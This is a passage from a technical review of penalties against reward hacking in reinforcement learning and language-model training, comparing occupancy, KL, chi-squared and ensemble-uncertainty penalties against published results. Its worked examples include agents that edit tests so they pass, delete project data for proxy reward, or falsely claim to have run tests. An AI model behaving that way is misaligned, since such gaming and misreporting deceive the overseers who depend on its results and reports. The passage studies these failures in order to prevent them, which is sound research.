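$$\frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O}>\frac{J_H-J_F}{D_H}>0.$$

For the penalty to work, the intended policy must gain more proxy reward per unit of divergence than the hacking policy does. Suppose the intended policy gains 2 points at a divergence of 1, while the hacking policy gains 6 points at a divergence of 4. The intended policy then scores highest with any penalty coefficient between 1.33 and 2. If the hacking policy's divergence is only 2.5, the coefficient would have to be both above 2.67 and below 2, so no coefficient works.

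The next table gives the percentage of ten seeds for which a suitable coefficient existed. The test requires policies with some randomness, so Opryshko and colleagues used softmax policies, which choose each action with a probability that depends on its estimated value, and $\varepsilon$-greedy policies, which usually choose the best action but pick a random one 5% of the time.

| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
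|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| $\varepsilon$-greedy | Square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| $\varepsilon$-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

No coefficient worked for any seed in Rocks and Diamonds, and most other percentages are low. Choosing a coefficient in practice would be harder than the table suggests, because different seeds may need different ones. However, the results depend heavily on how the policies randomise. With the chi-squared penalty, changing from softmax to $\varepsilon$-greedy policies raises the percentage from 0% to 60% in Box Moving and lowers it from 100% to 40% in Absent Supervisor.

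The test also compares three fixed policies without training any with ORPO. Training could find a policy between the reference and the intended one that improves the true reward without hacking. In the pandemic simulator, for example, ORPO improved on the reference but remained far from the policy trained on the true reward. Passing the test doesn't guarantee success either, because training might find another hacking policy that scores even better under the penalty.

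Results in the tomato gridworlds seem to depend heavily on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues used ORPO in one gridworld and raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17, while the feasibility test, run in another, found a suitable coefficient in at most 30% of seeds. The gridworlds differ in their details, but so do the reference policies. The ORPO experiment's reference policy had learned from the true reward in the full environment and needed only to make fewer random moves. The feasibility test's reference policy had learned in a world without the bucket, so it may have been further from the intended policy. Occupancy penalties are likely to help most when good behaviour is already common under the reference policy.

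Opryshko and colleagues propose a different method that screens the agent's training data. When a new experience has a surprising reward, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without it. It scores both using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. In their four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method achieved about as much true reward as training on the true reward.

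The method doesn't need a reference policy, but it needs initial data free of reward hacking. In the tomato world, it also needs a model of the environment that the bucket can't distort. Much of its success may come from the initial data. Freezing a reward model trained on those data, without screening later experiences, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Opryshko and colleagues did not run ORPO on the same tasks, so their results don't show which method would earn more true reward.

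## Whether occupancy and action-level penalties differ for language models

Occupancy penalties did well in the simulators because a small change in dosing or driving can lead to very different states. A language model that answers one prompt changes only the text it is writing. In that setting, an occupancy penalty based on KL equals the usual action-level penalty, whether we treat the whole reply as one action or each token as an action. With chi-squared, that choice matters a great deal. For agents that run commands or hold long conversations, whether the two penalties differ depends on what we count as a state.

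### A reply as a single action

Suppose a prompt $s$ comes from a dataset with probability $\mu_0(s)$, the model gives a reply $a$, and the task ends. The policy's occupancy measure is then $\mu_\pi(s,a)=\mu_0(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$, and the ratio between the trained and reference policies is

$$\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)}=\frac{\mu_0(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu_0(s)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

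Every f-divergence, including KL and chi-squared, is an average of some function of this ratio, so the occupancy divergence equals the action divergence averaged over prompts (Lemma A.6 in *Correlated Proxies*).

### A reply as a sequence of tokens

We can also treat each token as an action. The state $s_t$ is then the prompt and the first $t$ tokens, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) calls this a rather simple decision process, because the chosen token determines the next state by a rule we know in advance. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state.

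Lemma A.7 in *Correlated Proxies* proves that the two KL penalties are equal under these conditions. Because a single sequence of tokens leads to each state,

$$\mu_\pi(s_t,a_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\prod_{i=0}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid s_i).$$

The reference policy's occupancy has the same first two factors, so they cancel in the ratio, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of token log-ratios. Let $K_i$ be the average KL divergence between the two policies' distributions for token $i$, over texts the trained policy writes. Averaging the log-ratios gives

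$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\sum_{i=0}^{t}K_i=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}K_i\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=i}^{\infty}\gamma^t=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^iK_i.$$

The middle step groups the terms that contain the same $K_i$. A change to token $i$ remains in all the longer texts that follow, and the weights of those texts add up to $\gamma^i$. The last expression is the discounted sum of the token-level divergences, which is the action-level KL penalty.

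As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the sum approaches $K_0+K_1+K_2+\dots$, which equals the KL divergence between the policies' distributions over whole replies, by the chain rule for KL. A developer who uses KL can therefore ignore whether the action is a token or a reply.

### Chi-squared depends on the unit

Chi-squared has no logarithm to turn the product into a sum. If the tokens are independent, the divergences multiply:

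$$1+\chi^2_{\text{reply}}=\prod_t\big(1+\chi^2_t\big).$$

Suppose the reference policy chooses between two equally likely tokens at every position, and training raises the probability of the first token to 55%. The chi-squared divergence per token is 0.01, and the KL divergence per token is 0.005.

| Length of reply | KL, either way | Chi-squared, summed over tokens | Chi-squared, whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
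| 100 tokens | 0.5 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 500 tokens | 2.5 | 5 | 144 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5.0 | 10 | about 21,000 |

The two versions of chi-squared can rank two changes in opposite orders. If training changes only one token, raising a word's probability from 1% to 50%, chi-squared is 24.3 under both versions. That is much larger than the value for the slight drift over 500 tokens when chi-squared is summed over tokens, but much smaller when it is computed over the whole reply.

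Theorem 5.1 supports the whole-reply version if the reward model scores whole replies and $r$ is the correlation between those scores and the true reward. At $r=0.9$, the penalty for the drift is 5.2 standard deviations of the proxy reward for a 500-token reply and 63 for a 1,000-token reply. Summing over tokens avoids this rapid growth but loses the theorem's guarantee. A policy could also reduce the whole-reply penalty by writing shorter replies, although reply length may be unrelated to whether the reward model is right.

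### What changes when the model acts in an environment

An agent works in turns. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the model's action at each turn is a piece of text, such as a block of code, and the environment returns an observation, such as the code's output. The state before each turn contains the instruction and all earlier actions and observations, a growing record we can call the transcript. Conversations work the same way, with the user's next message as the observation, as in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026).

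Web search results and user replies can vary even after the same history. This randomness violates the first condition of Lemma A.7, and Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to diverge once developers train models on tool use and long conversations. But randomness alone does not make the KL versions of these penalties differ. A transcript's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's observation probabilities. Given the history, the observation probabilities are the same under every policy, so they cancel in the ratio of the transcript's probabilities under two policies, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

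The penalties can differ only if the state leaves out some of the history, so that several transcripts lead to the same state. The state of a computer's files is one example. An agent may rename a file with one command or three, and explain its work in different words, but the files end up the same. *RefactorBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-file code changes, also treats the environment's state as separate from the transcript, because an agent sees only part of that state.

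Merging transcripts into fewer states cannot increase the KL divergence between two policies, so the divergence between their final environment states is at most the sum of their token-level KL divergences. In the four-state environment, the action-level KL penalty needed a coefficient of 254 at a discount of 0.99 and 2,600 at 0.999, where the horizon is longer. These coefficients were so large because the calculation averaged the penalty over steps, as Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem does. Language-model training usually sums the penalty over all the tokens, which lowers the required coefficients to about 2.5 and 2.6, both below the 5.9 that the occupancy KL penalty needs. The argument from long horizons therefore does not apply to the KL penalty that developers normally use with language models.

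An occupancy penalty could be useful for agents because it could ignore changes in wording. Suppose that training makes a coding agent's word choice drift in a 500-token report, as in the earlier example, and also makes the agent run a command that deletes the project's data in 5% of tasks, up from 0.1%.

| Change | KL between transcripts | KL between outcomes (data kept or deleted) |
|---|---|---|
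| New wording in the report | 2.5 | 0 |
| More deletions | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If each deletion raises the proxy reward by 10 points, the average gain is 0.49 points, and a KL penalty needs a coefficient of about 3.3 to cancel it. With that coefficient, the penalty on transcripts also subtracts 8.3 points for the harmless change of wording, while the penalty on outcomes subtracts nothing for it.

### Occupancy penalties for multi-step tasks

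*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applies an occupancy constraint directly to language models to extend DPO to tasks with several turns. The normalising constants in DPO cancel when comparing two replies to the same prompt, but not when comparing multi-turn trajectories, which pass through different states with different constants.

Their solution is to replace the action-level KL penalty with the KL divergence between state-action occupancies. If we could choose the occupancies freely, the best ones would be

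$$\mu^*(s,a)=\frac1Z\,\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta},$$

with a single constant $Z$ for every state. Trajectories also differ in length, so Shi and colleagues divide each one's discounted reward by the sum of its discount weights, which makes $Z$ cancel. They then expand the occupancies into products of probabilities, and the environment's probabilities cancel too. The score that their method, DMPO, gives a trajectory of $T$ turns is

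$$\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(t,T)\,\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \phi(t,T)=\gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

With ten turns and $\gamma=0.9$, the weight $\phi$ is 1 for the first turn, 0.37 for the sixth and 0.06 for the last. Stopping the proof of Lemma A.7 after $T$ steps gives these weights. The derivation starts from occupancies, but the final loss contains only action-level log-ratios with more weight on early turns, and no term measures what happened to the environment.

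Shi and colleagues justify the occupancy constraint by arguing that it reduces compounding errors. In imitation learning, training a policy to match an expert's occupancies encourages it to return to the expert's path after a mistake. An agent whose state is the transcript cannot return in this sense, because the transcript still contains the mistake. Any advantage of DMPO over DPO must then come from the weights or from the correction for length.

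They tested DMPO on a simulated shopping site (WebShop, with 1,938 training tasks), text-based science experiments (ScienceWorld, 1,483) and simulated household tasks (ALFWorld, 3,321), and reported that it outperformed other training methods. The scores measure how well agents completed the tasks, so they don't show whether the constraint stops an agent from exploiting a faulty reward.

Penalties on whole trajectories have the same limitation. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) trains agents with a trajectory-level version of DPO, in which the log-ratio for a trajectory is the sum of the log-ratios for its actions. The paper criticises this loss because comparing two complete trajectories doesn't identify which steps made one succeed and the other fail.

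Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, also penalise the KL divergence between occupancies. They assume a deterministic environment, but several sequences of actions may lead to the same state, so their penalty can differ from the action-level one. They choose the best occupancies subject to a flow constraint, which requires the time spent in each state to match the time that policies can arrive there. Each state $s$ then has a multiplier $\alpha(s)$ (the state's value), and the reward for an action that leads from $s$ to $s'$ is

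$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\mu^*(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)}+\beta+\alpha(s)-\gamma\,\alpha(s').$$

When we add up discounted rewards along a trajectory, each $\gamma\,\alpha(s')$ cancels the $\alpha$ of the next state, leaving only the starting state's $\alpha$. Two trajectories from the same start share this term, so it does not affect how they compare. The cancellation requires deterministic transitions. If an action can lead to several states, the formula contains the average of $\alpha$ over those states, which generally differs from the $\alpha$ of the state the agent actually entered.

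Shi and colleagues' formula leaves out the flow constraint, so it can assign a higher occupancy to a state without raising the occupancy of the actions that lead there. They acknowledge that the ideal occupancies may be unreachable and describe DMPO as a good approximation.

Nika and colleagues' loss keeps the occupancy ratios, so using it requires the reference policy's occupancy of every state-action pair in the data. They note that this is hard to compute and suggest treating its contribution as a hyperparameter to tune. But that contribution differs for each pair of trajectories, so a single tuned constant would discard the information about which trajectory the reference policy favours. They also assume that the logarithm of the occupancy is a weighted sum of known features, apart from a normalising constant. They leave more general settings and large-scale experiments to future work.

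### Which state to measure

For an agent, a useful penalty needs a state that records what a reward hack would change and omits harmless variation. The reward's own inputs are a tempting choice, but they may not be enough. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, tests check the environment at the end of the task and give a reward of 1 or 0, however the agent got there. Suppose a reference policy solves 19.9% of coding tasks, passes another 0.1% by editing the tests, and fails the remaining 80%. Two trained policies both pass 90%, but one solves more tasks and the other edits more tests:

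| Policy | KL, pass or fail only | KL, also recording edited tests | Chi-squared, pass or fail only | Chi-squared, also recording edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 89.9%, edits tests in 0.1% | 1.15 | 1.15 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Solves 19.9%, edits tests in 70.1% | 1.15 | 4.39 | 3.1 | 491 |

If the state contains only the test result, both policies receive the same penalty. Also recording whether the tests changed makes the penalty for editing them much larger, especially with chi-squared divergence. But the developer has to anticipate that the tests might change.

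Recording everything avoids having to anticipate the hack, but it brings back the problem with transcripts. If the state includes the exact contents of every file, two correct programs with different variable names count as different states, and the reference policy may never have produced either. A practical state would probably record something in between, such as which files the agent changed, what permissions it altered, whom it contacted and how much it spent. It should also include the task, because deleting a database is right only if the user asks for it.

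Some failures do not show up in such a list. For example, an agent may falsely claim that it ran the tests, and the files will look the same as if it had. If the user also cares about honest reports, the true reward depends on more than the recorded state, and the state-only version of Theorem 5.1 no longer applies. Adding features of the final message to the recorded state would help, or the developer could keep a smaller action-level penalty alongside the occupancy penalty.

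*StateAlign* (2026) uses a much coarser state, sorting an agent's situation into five types: the agent can act now, must ask the user for information, must look something up, cannot do the task with the available tools, or has finished. The method edits tool definitions and conversation histories to create about 30,000 training examples, and teaches the agent to respond appropriately to each type. It does not penalise divergence from a reference policy. A penalty on pairs of situation type and response could detect a policy that increasingly acts when it should ask, but not one that deletes the wrong file while carrying out a valid request.

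In some systems, transcripts merge even if the developer does not choose to merge them. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) trains models that edit their own context during a task and continue from the edited version. Two different histories can then produce the same context, so the second condition of Lemma A.7 may fail. An occupancy KL penalty over contexts could be smaller than the action-level penalty, because it would not count differences that the model has erased.

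Environment states are also harder to measure than text. One pass through the reference model gives the probability of the actions in any transcript, but no formula gives the probability that the reference policy leaves a project's files in a certain condition. Developers would have to run both policies in a sandbox and train a discriminator on the results, as ORPO does. Rare outcomes make this difficult. If the reference policy deletes data once in a thousand tasks, there is a 37% chance that a thousand recorded runs contain no deletion. The true chi-squared penalty depends heavily on that small probability, and the recordings would provide almost no information about it.

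A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trains a language-model agent with an occupancy penalty on environment states, though one may exist. Such training might not work, since Opryshko and colleagues often found no workable coefficient in a gridworld test, even with occupancies estimated from 1,000 runs of each policy.

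## Whether reward-model disagreement tracks error better than KL does

A KL penalty grows when training makes a response more likely, whether or not the reward model scores that response correctly. An uncertainty penalty should track reward-model error better if uncertainty is highest for the responses the reward model overrates. Four studies are relevant, but none compares both KL and uncertainty with reward error on the same responses, so they can't show which tracks error better. Two show that an uncertainty signal rises where the reward model is wrong, and another shows that ensembles miss errors their members share.

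### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test needs gold rewards for an optimised policy's own responses, to show how much the proxy overestimates the reward of each one. The experimenter can then compare that error with the response's uncertainty estimate and with its log-ratio $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, which the KL penalty penalises.

Averages over a training run are not enough. KL, uncertainty and reward error all tend to rise as training continues, so they will correlate even if neither signal can pick out the overrated responses at a given moment. Suppose we examine two responses early in training and two later:

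| Stage | Response | Reward error | Log-ratio | Ensemble spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Scored correctly | 0 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Early | Overrated | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Late | Scored correctly | 0 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Late | Overrated | 2 | 10 | 0.9 |

The average error quadruples between the two stages, and both signals rise with it. Comparing the stages therefore doesn't show that, within each one, the log-ratio is higher for the correctly scored response than for the overrated one. A KL penalty would penalise the correctly scored response more.

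The comparison should also include the proxy score. High scores are more likely than low ones to be overestimates, so an uncertainty estimate that only rose with the score would seem informative while adding no information beyond the score itself.

The comparison should also use a policy trained with the penalty being tested. Training with a penalty favours responses that have a high score and a small penalty, so the errors that remain are the ones the penalty misses. A signal that tracks error well during ordinary training may therefore stop doing so once developers use it as a penalty.

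### Reward models that agree on the test set and disagree later

Ensembles can reveal uncertainty only if their members differ. Coste and colleagues' reward models all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much sharing a pretrained model limits an ensemble. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. Fine-tuning each model five times with different seeds gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

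These reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and model size. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining picked different ones more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for an assistant's replies.

Eisenstein and colleagues also used one reward model to select the best response, then scored that response with the others. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model gave it higher scores than models from other runs did, and this gap remained at 3 billion parameters. Shared pretraining therefore leads to shared overestimates, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed will understate its uncertainty.

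They then measured disagreement during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps they sampled five summaries of each post from the current policy and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak. It was also lower between reward models with different pretraining.

This is what an uncertainty penalty needs, but it also means that disagreement rose along with KL. The rank correlations don't show whether the models disagreed about the responses they scored wrongly. Agreement can even fall harmlessly if the trained policy writes five nearly identical summaries, because tiny differences in score then decide their order, and accurate reward models may rank them differently.

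Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of ways to combine reward-model scores gives more reason for doubt. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and best-of-N on Reddit summaries, a single model produced a win rate of 85.3% against the SFT model, according to a larger T5 reward model. Averaging five models that differed in fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. The mean ignores disagreement, yet it was usually at or near the top when compared with the median, the minimum, and the mean minus one standard deviation. The differences were generally small, and the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation were slightly ahead only for the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

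If disagreement identified overrated responses well, subtracting it should have produced a clearer improvement. Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging out the mistakes of individual reward models, although a different weight on the standard deviation might have worked better.

The choice of judge also affected the results. The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it judged, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those data, and found more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs. A gold model that shares the proxy's mistakes will make any uncertainty signal look better than it is, because the evaluation doesn't count the shared mistakes that the signal misses.

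### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the policies' outputs that ensembles of differently pretrained reward models did not prevent. When they trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of replies in list format rose to about 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post, allowing for gaps. When they trained a policy to write factually consistent news summaries, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong.

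The lists are the most surprising case, because the labellers had shown no preference for them. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies, so the reward models must have extrapolated in the same direction to score lists highly. But preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so the reward models had learned a real but weak preference for length, which training then exaggerated.

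Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of ensembles. Members tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad, but they can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data, which is where reinforcement learning moves the policy.

However, these experiments trained on the ensemble's average score, so they don't directly test a penalty on disagreement. Such a penalty might have helped with the lists. Only three of the five reward models, when used alone, produced policies that used lists about half the time, which suggests that the other two rewarded lists less. All five led to shorter news summaries, so subtracting the spread of their scores would probably have had little effect on summary length.

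KL does respond to changes that the whole ensemble approves of. If the reference policy used lists in 8% of its replies, raising the share to 50% adds at least

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.08}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.92}\approx 0.61\text{ nats},$$

even if all the reward models give lists the same high score. At $\beta=0.05$, however, the penalty for this change is only 0.03 points. Eisenstein and colleagues describe the KL penalty and better reward models as complementary, because at a given KL their ensembles usually led to better responses than a single reward model did.

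### Uncertainty measured from the compared responses

Measuring how far a response is from the reward model's data can catch shared extrapolation. The last-layer confidence width that Zhang and colleagues use measures this distance, since it is large when a response's embedding is unlike those of the responses people compared. Their test comes closest to the fair comparison.

They used two datasets, one of dialogues with an AI assistant and one of Reddit summaries. For each, a 13-billion-parameter gold model relabelled the comparisons. They flipped 30% of the labels at random and trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on the result. They then ran PPO for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty, recording the policy's responses, the gold reward, the proxy reward and the confidence width every 10 steps.

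On both datasets the width rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. Zhang and colleagues compared the width with the spread of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are about as large as the single proxy. The spread followed the gap less closely, and on the summaries it did not rise steadily. Using five of the small models did not fix this. Small reward models also learn preferences less well, so the comparison doesn't separate the method of estimating uncertainty from the quality of the reward model. Zhang and colleagues also included an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models, but claim an advantage only over ensembles of similar total size.

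They also tried a Gaussian process, which estimates uncertainty from a response's similarity to known examples. It used the same embeddings and did about as well on the dialogues. On the summaries, its uncertainty rose between steps 100 and 500 but the confidence width did not, even though the proxy and gold rewards still agreed during those steps. Two reasonable measures of distance from the same data can therefore give different indications of whether the score has become unreliable.

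Zhang and colleagues did not test KL as a predictor of the gap. Without a penalty, the policy's KL divergence almost certainly grew during training, so it probably rose with the gap too. Gao and colleagues had already found that, for a fixed method, KL predicts quite well when the gold reward will peak. The experiment shows that the confidence width contains information about reward error, but not that it contains more than KL does. Anyone with the logged responses could check this with little extra work by computing their log-ratios.

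The gold model in this set-up supplied the labels for the proxy and was also the standard for measuring the proxy's errors, so a systematic bias in human labels could never appear as an error. The test covers mistakes that come from random label noise, limited data and imperfect fitting.

### What AdvPO's training results add

AdvPO, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on this width, kept the gold reward high in the same set-up, while PPO's gold reward eventually fell. But the AdvPO policy also stayed close to the reference in KL divergence, so we can't tell from this result whether the uncertainty penalty steered the policy away from responses that the proxy overrated or just kept it near its starting point.

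For a more realistic test, they trained reward models on human preferences and gave all the policies a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its two judgments conflicted or it called a tie. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the first method won and lost, and leaves out ties.

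| Comparison | Dialogues, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Width penalty on each response, against PPO | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| Width penalty on each response, against an ensemble penalty | 39.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 26 |
| AdvPO, against PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO, against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |

The first row isolates what an uncertainty penalty adds to a KL penalty. On the dialogues, the width penalty won on 67 of 200 prompts and lost on 54. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. The evidence from the summaries is stronger, although there were only 100 prompts.

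Much of AdvPO's lead on the summaries came from its reference responses, which were good summaries from the dataset. Its margin over ordinary PPO was 57 points, but fell to 16 when PPO used the same reference responses.

Zhang and colleagues' method of choosing the final models may have helped AdvPO too. For PPO they took the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which an over-optimised policy can easily have. For AdvPO they required a high reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty. Applying the second rule to PPO would have shown how much of AdvPO's advantage came from stopping at a better time.

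### Responses outside the reward model's training data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measure distance from the reward model's training data one token at a time. Their reward model keeps its language-modelling output alongside the score, and they train it to predict both the next token of the responses in the comparisons and which response people prefer. They call a token unsupported if the model gives it a probability below one in 10,000, and a response unsupported if it contains any such token.

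Like the confidence width, this test doesn't penalize a response just because the reference policy would rarely write it, as long as the comparisons contain similar text.

Dai and colleagues tested whether unsupported responses are the ones the proxy gets wrong. They paired each response from three PPO runs with the initial model's response to the same prompt. They then measured how often the proxy preferred the same response as an 8-billion-parameter gold model, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

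| Run | Agreement on supported responses | Agreement on unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

In every run, the proxy was less reliable on unsupported responses than on supported ones, by 9 to 18 percentage points. This is direct evidence that distance from the reward model's data predicts error on an optimised policy's own responses. However, it is a weak signal for identifying individual errors. If half the responses in the first run were unsupported, the label would apply to 63% of the proxy's wrong judgements and 43% of its correct ones. About a quarter of the judgements on supported responses were also wrong, and a penalty on unsupported tokens does not address those errors.

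Some of the difference may come from training time and response length. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued, and errors of every kind were probably growing too. A long response also has more chances to include an unusual token. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, a 100-token response would be unsupported 10% of the time and a 500-token response 39% of the time. Dai and colleagues found that PPO's responses approached the maximum length, so the label may partly reflect length. The log-ratio to the reference policy might have separated correct from incorrect judgements just as well, but they did not compute it for these responses.

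### Intervals calibrated on held-out ratings

None of these signals has a natural scale. A spread of 0.5 between reward models doesn't mean that the score is likely to be wrong by 0.5. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, address this with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to adjust prediction intervals until they contain the right answer as often as they should. Their method needs numerical ratings instead of comparisons, and it has four steps:

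1. Train the reward model to predict quantiles of the rating a response will receive. With 21 quantiles, for example, the possible ratings fall into 20 bins, each with a predicted probability of 5%.
2. For each response in a held-out set, find the smallest number of adjacent bins such that the narrowest block of that size contains the actual rating.
3. Choose a number of bins large enough to cover about 90% of the held-out ratings.
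4. For a new response, take the narrowest block with that many bins. Its width is the uncertainty.

If new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the intervals contain the true rating at least 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning breaks this condition because it changes the distribution of responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during training may make the intervals unreliable.

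The gap between the predicted quantiles also includes label noise, so it stays large when raters disagree about a response, even if the reward model predicts their average rating perfectly. For a response unlike any in the training data, the quantiles are extrapolations and may not be far apart.

Pan and colleagues evaluated the intervals on held-out ratings from three datasets. They measured how well the reward model predicted ratings for the half of the responses with the lowest uncertainty. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

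| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best other method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Calibrated intervals | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The intervals beat the ensemble by a wide margin and the best alternative by a small one. But these figures depend on how accurately each method predicts ratings as well as on how well its uncertainty estimates track its errors, so a method could score best through better predictions alone. The figures also don't measure calibration in the usual sense, which is how often the 90% intervals contain the rating.

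Pan and colleagues propose using the intervals in GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their method multiplies each response's advantage, its distance from that average, by a factor that shrinks as the interval widens. In their illustration, a concise and helpful answer scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the group average is 9. A wide interval would shrink the padded answer's advantage almost to zero.

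This can't turn a positive advantage negative, as subtracting a penalty can, so training still slightly reinforces the padded answer. The average also stays inflated at 9, so the helpful answer still counts as below average and becomes less likely. The experiments concern offline prediction and leave broader tests in online RLHF to future work, although the abstract claims that the method reduces reward hacking.

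### KL and uncertainty penalties compared by training results

Dai and colleagues trained policies with KL and with uncertainty penalties, starting from the same reward models. Their own method changes the value network, which estimates the expected reward of a partly written response. The method assigns unsupported tokens a value below any that a real response could have and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. They compared it with unpenalized PPO, a KL penalty, a cap on the proxy reward, and ensembles of four reward models that used either the variance rule or the worst-case rule.

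The supported-token method reached the highest gold reward with each of three proxy sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and its gold reward kept rising. Most of the other methods over-optimised. In a separate experiment, the reward model learned from UltraFeedback's AI-generated preference labels instead of the gold model's labels. GPT-4o preferred the supported-token method's responses to the worst-case ensemble's 57% of the time. That experiment did not include a KL-penalised policy.

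Response lengths suggest that the reward models overrated long answers, and that the KL penalty limited the effect of this error while ensemble disagreement did not. Responses grew almost to the maximum length under the variance rule, as they did without any penalty, but stayed shorter with the KL penalty and with the worst-case rule. This pattern would occur if all four reward models overrated long answers, because their variance would stay small. A larger weight on the variance might have changed the result, and the lengths alone don't show which of the long answers the proxy overrated.

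Dai and colleagues trained policies with several KL coefficients and found over-optimisation at KL distances where the policy restricted to supported tokens was still improving. Gold reward can therefore be rising or falling at the same KL, depending on the direction in which the policy has moved. KL is more useful for deciding when to stop one kind of training run than for judging whether the reward model scored a particular response correctly.

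These training results don't show which signal tracks error better, because they also depend on the coefficient and on how the algorithm applies the penalty. A more accurate signal can produce a worse policy if its coefficient is badly chosen.

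## Whether uncertainty penalties stop over-optimisation without a KL penalty

In the most direct test, a 2023 study of small models, penalising disagreement within an ensemble of reward models prevented over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling but only reduced it in reinforcement learning. Preventing it in reinforcement learning also took a small KL penalty. Later studies measure uncertainty in other ways, but they don't test whether an uncertainty penalty alone prevents over-optimisation when training language models, because they keep the KL term, only select among finished responses, or use simple simulated environments.

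### Ensemble penalties in best-of-N and in PPO

Coste and colleagues rebuilt Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their gold model had 7 billion. They trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. In a second version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

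The best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 sampled answers per prompt. With ensembles of five 44-million-parameter models, the worst-case and variance rules did not over-optimise with either clean or noisy labels. The mean rule over-optimised with noisy labels. All three rules still ended with a higher gold reward than single reward models did on average, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

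Although best-of-N has no KL term, the number of samples limits how far it can move from the reference policy. At 12,500 samples the divergence is 8.4 nats, and doubling the number adds only 0.7. PPO has no such limit, so it is a harder test:

| Reward | KL coefficient | Result in PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 0 | Over-optimisation |
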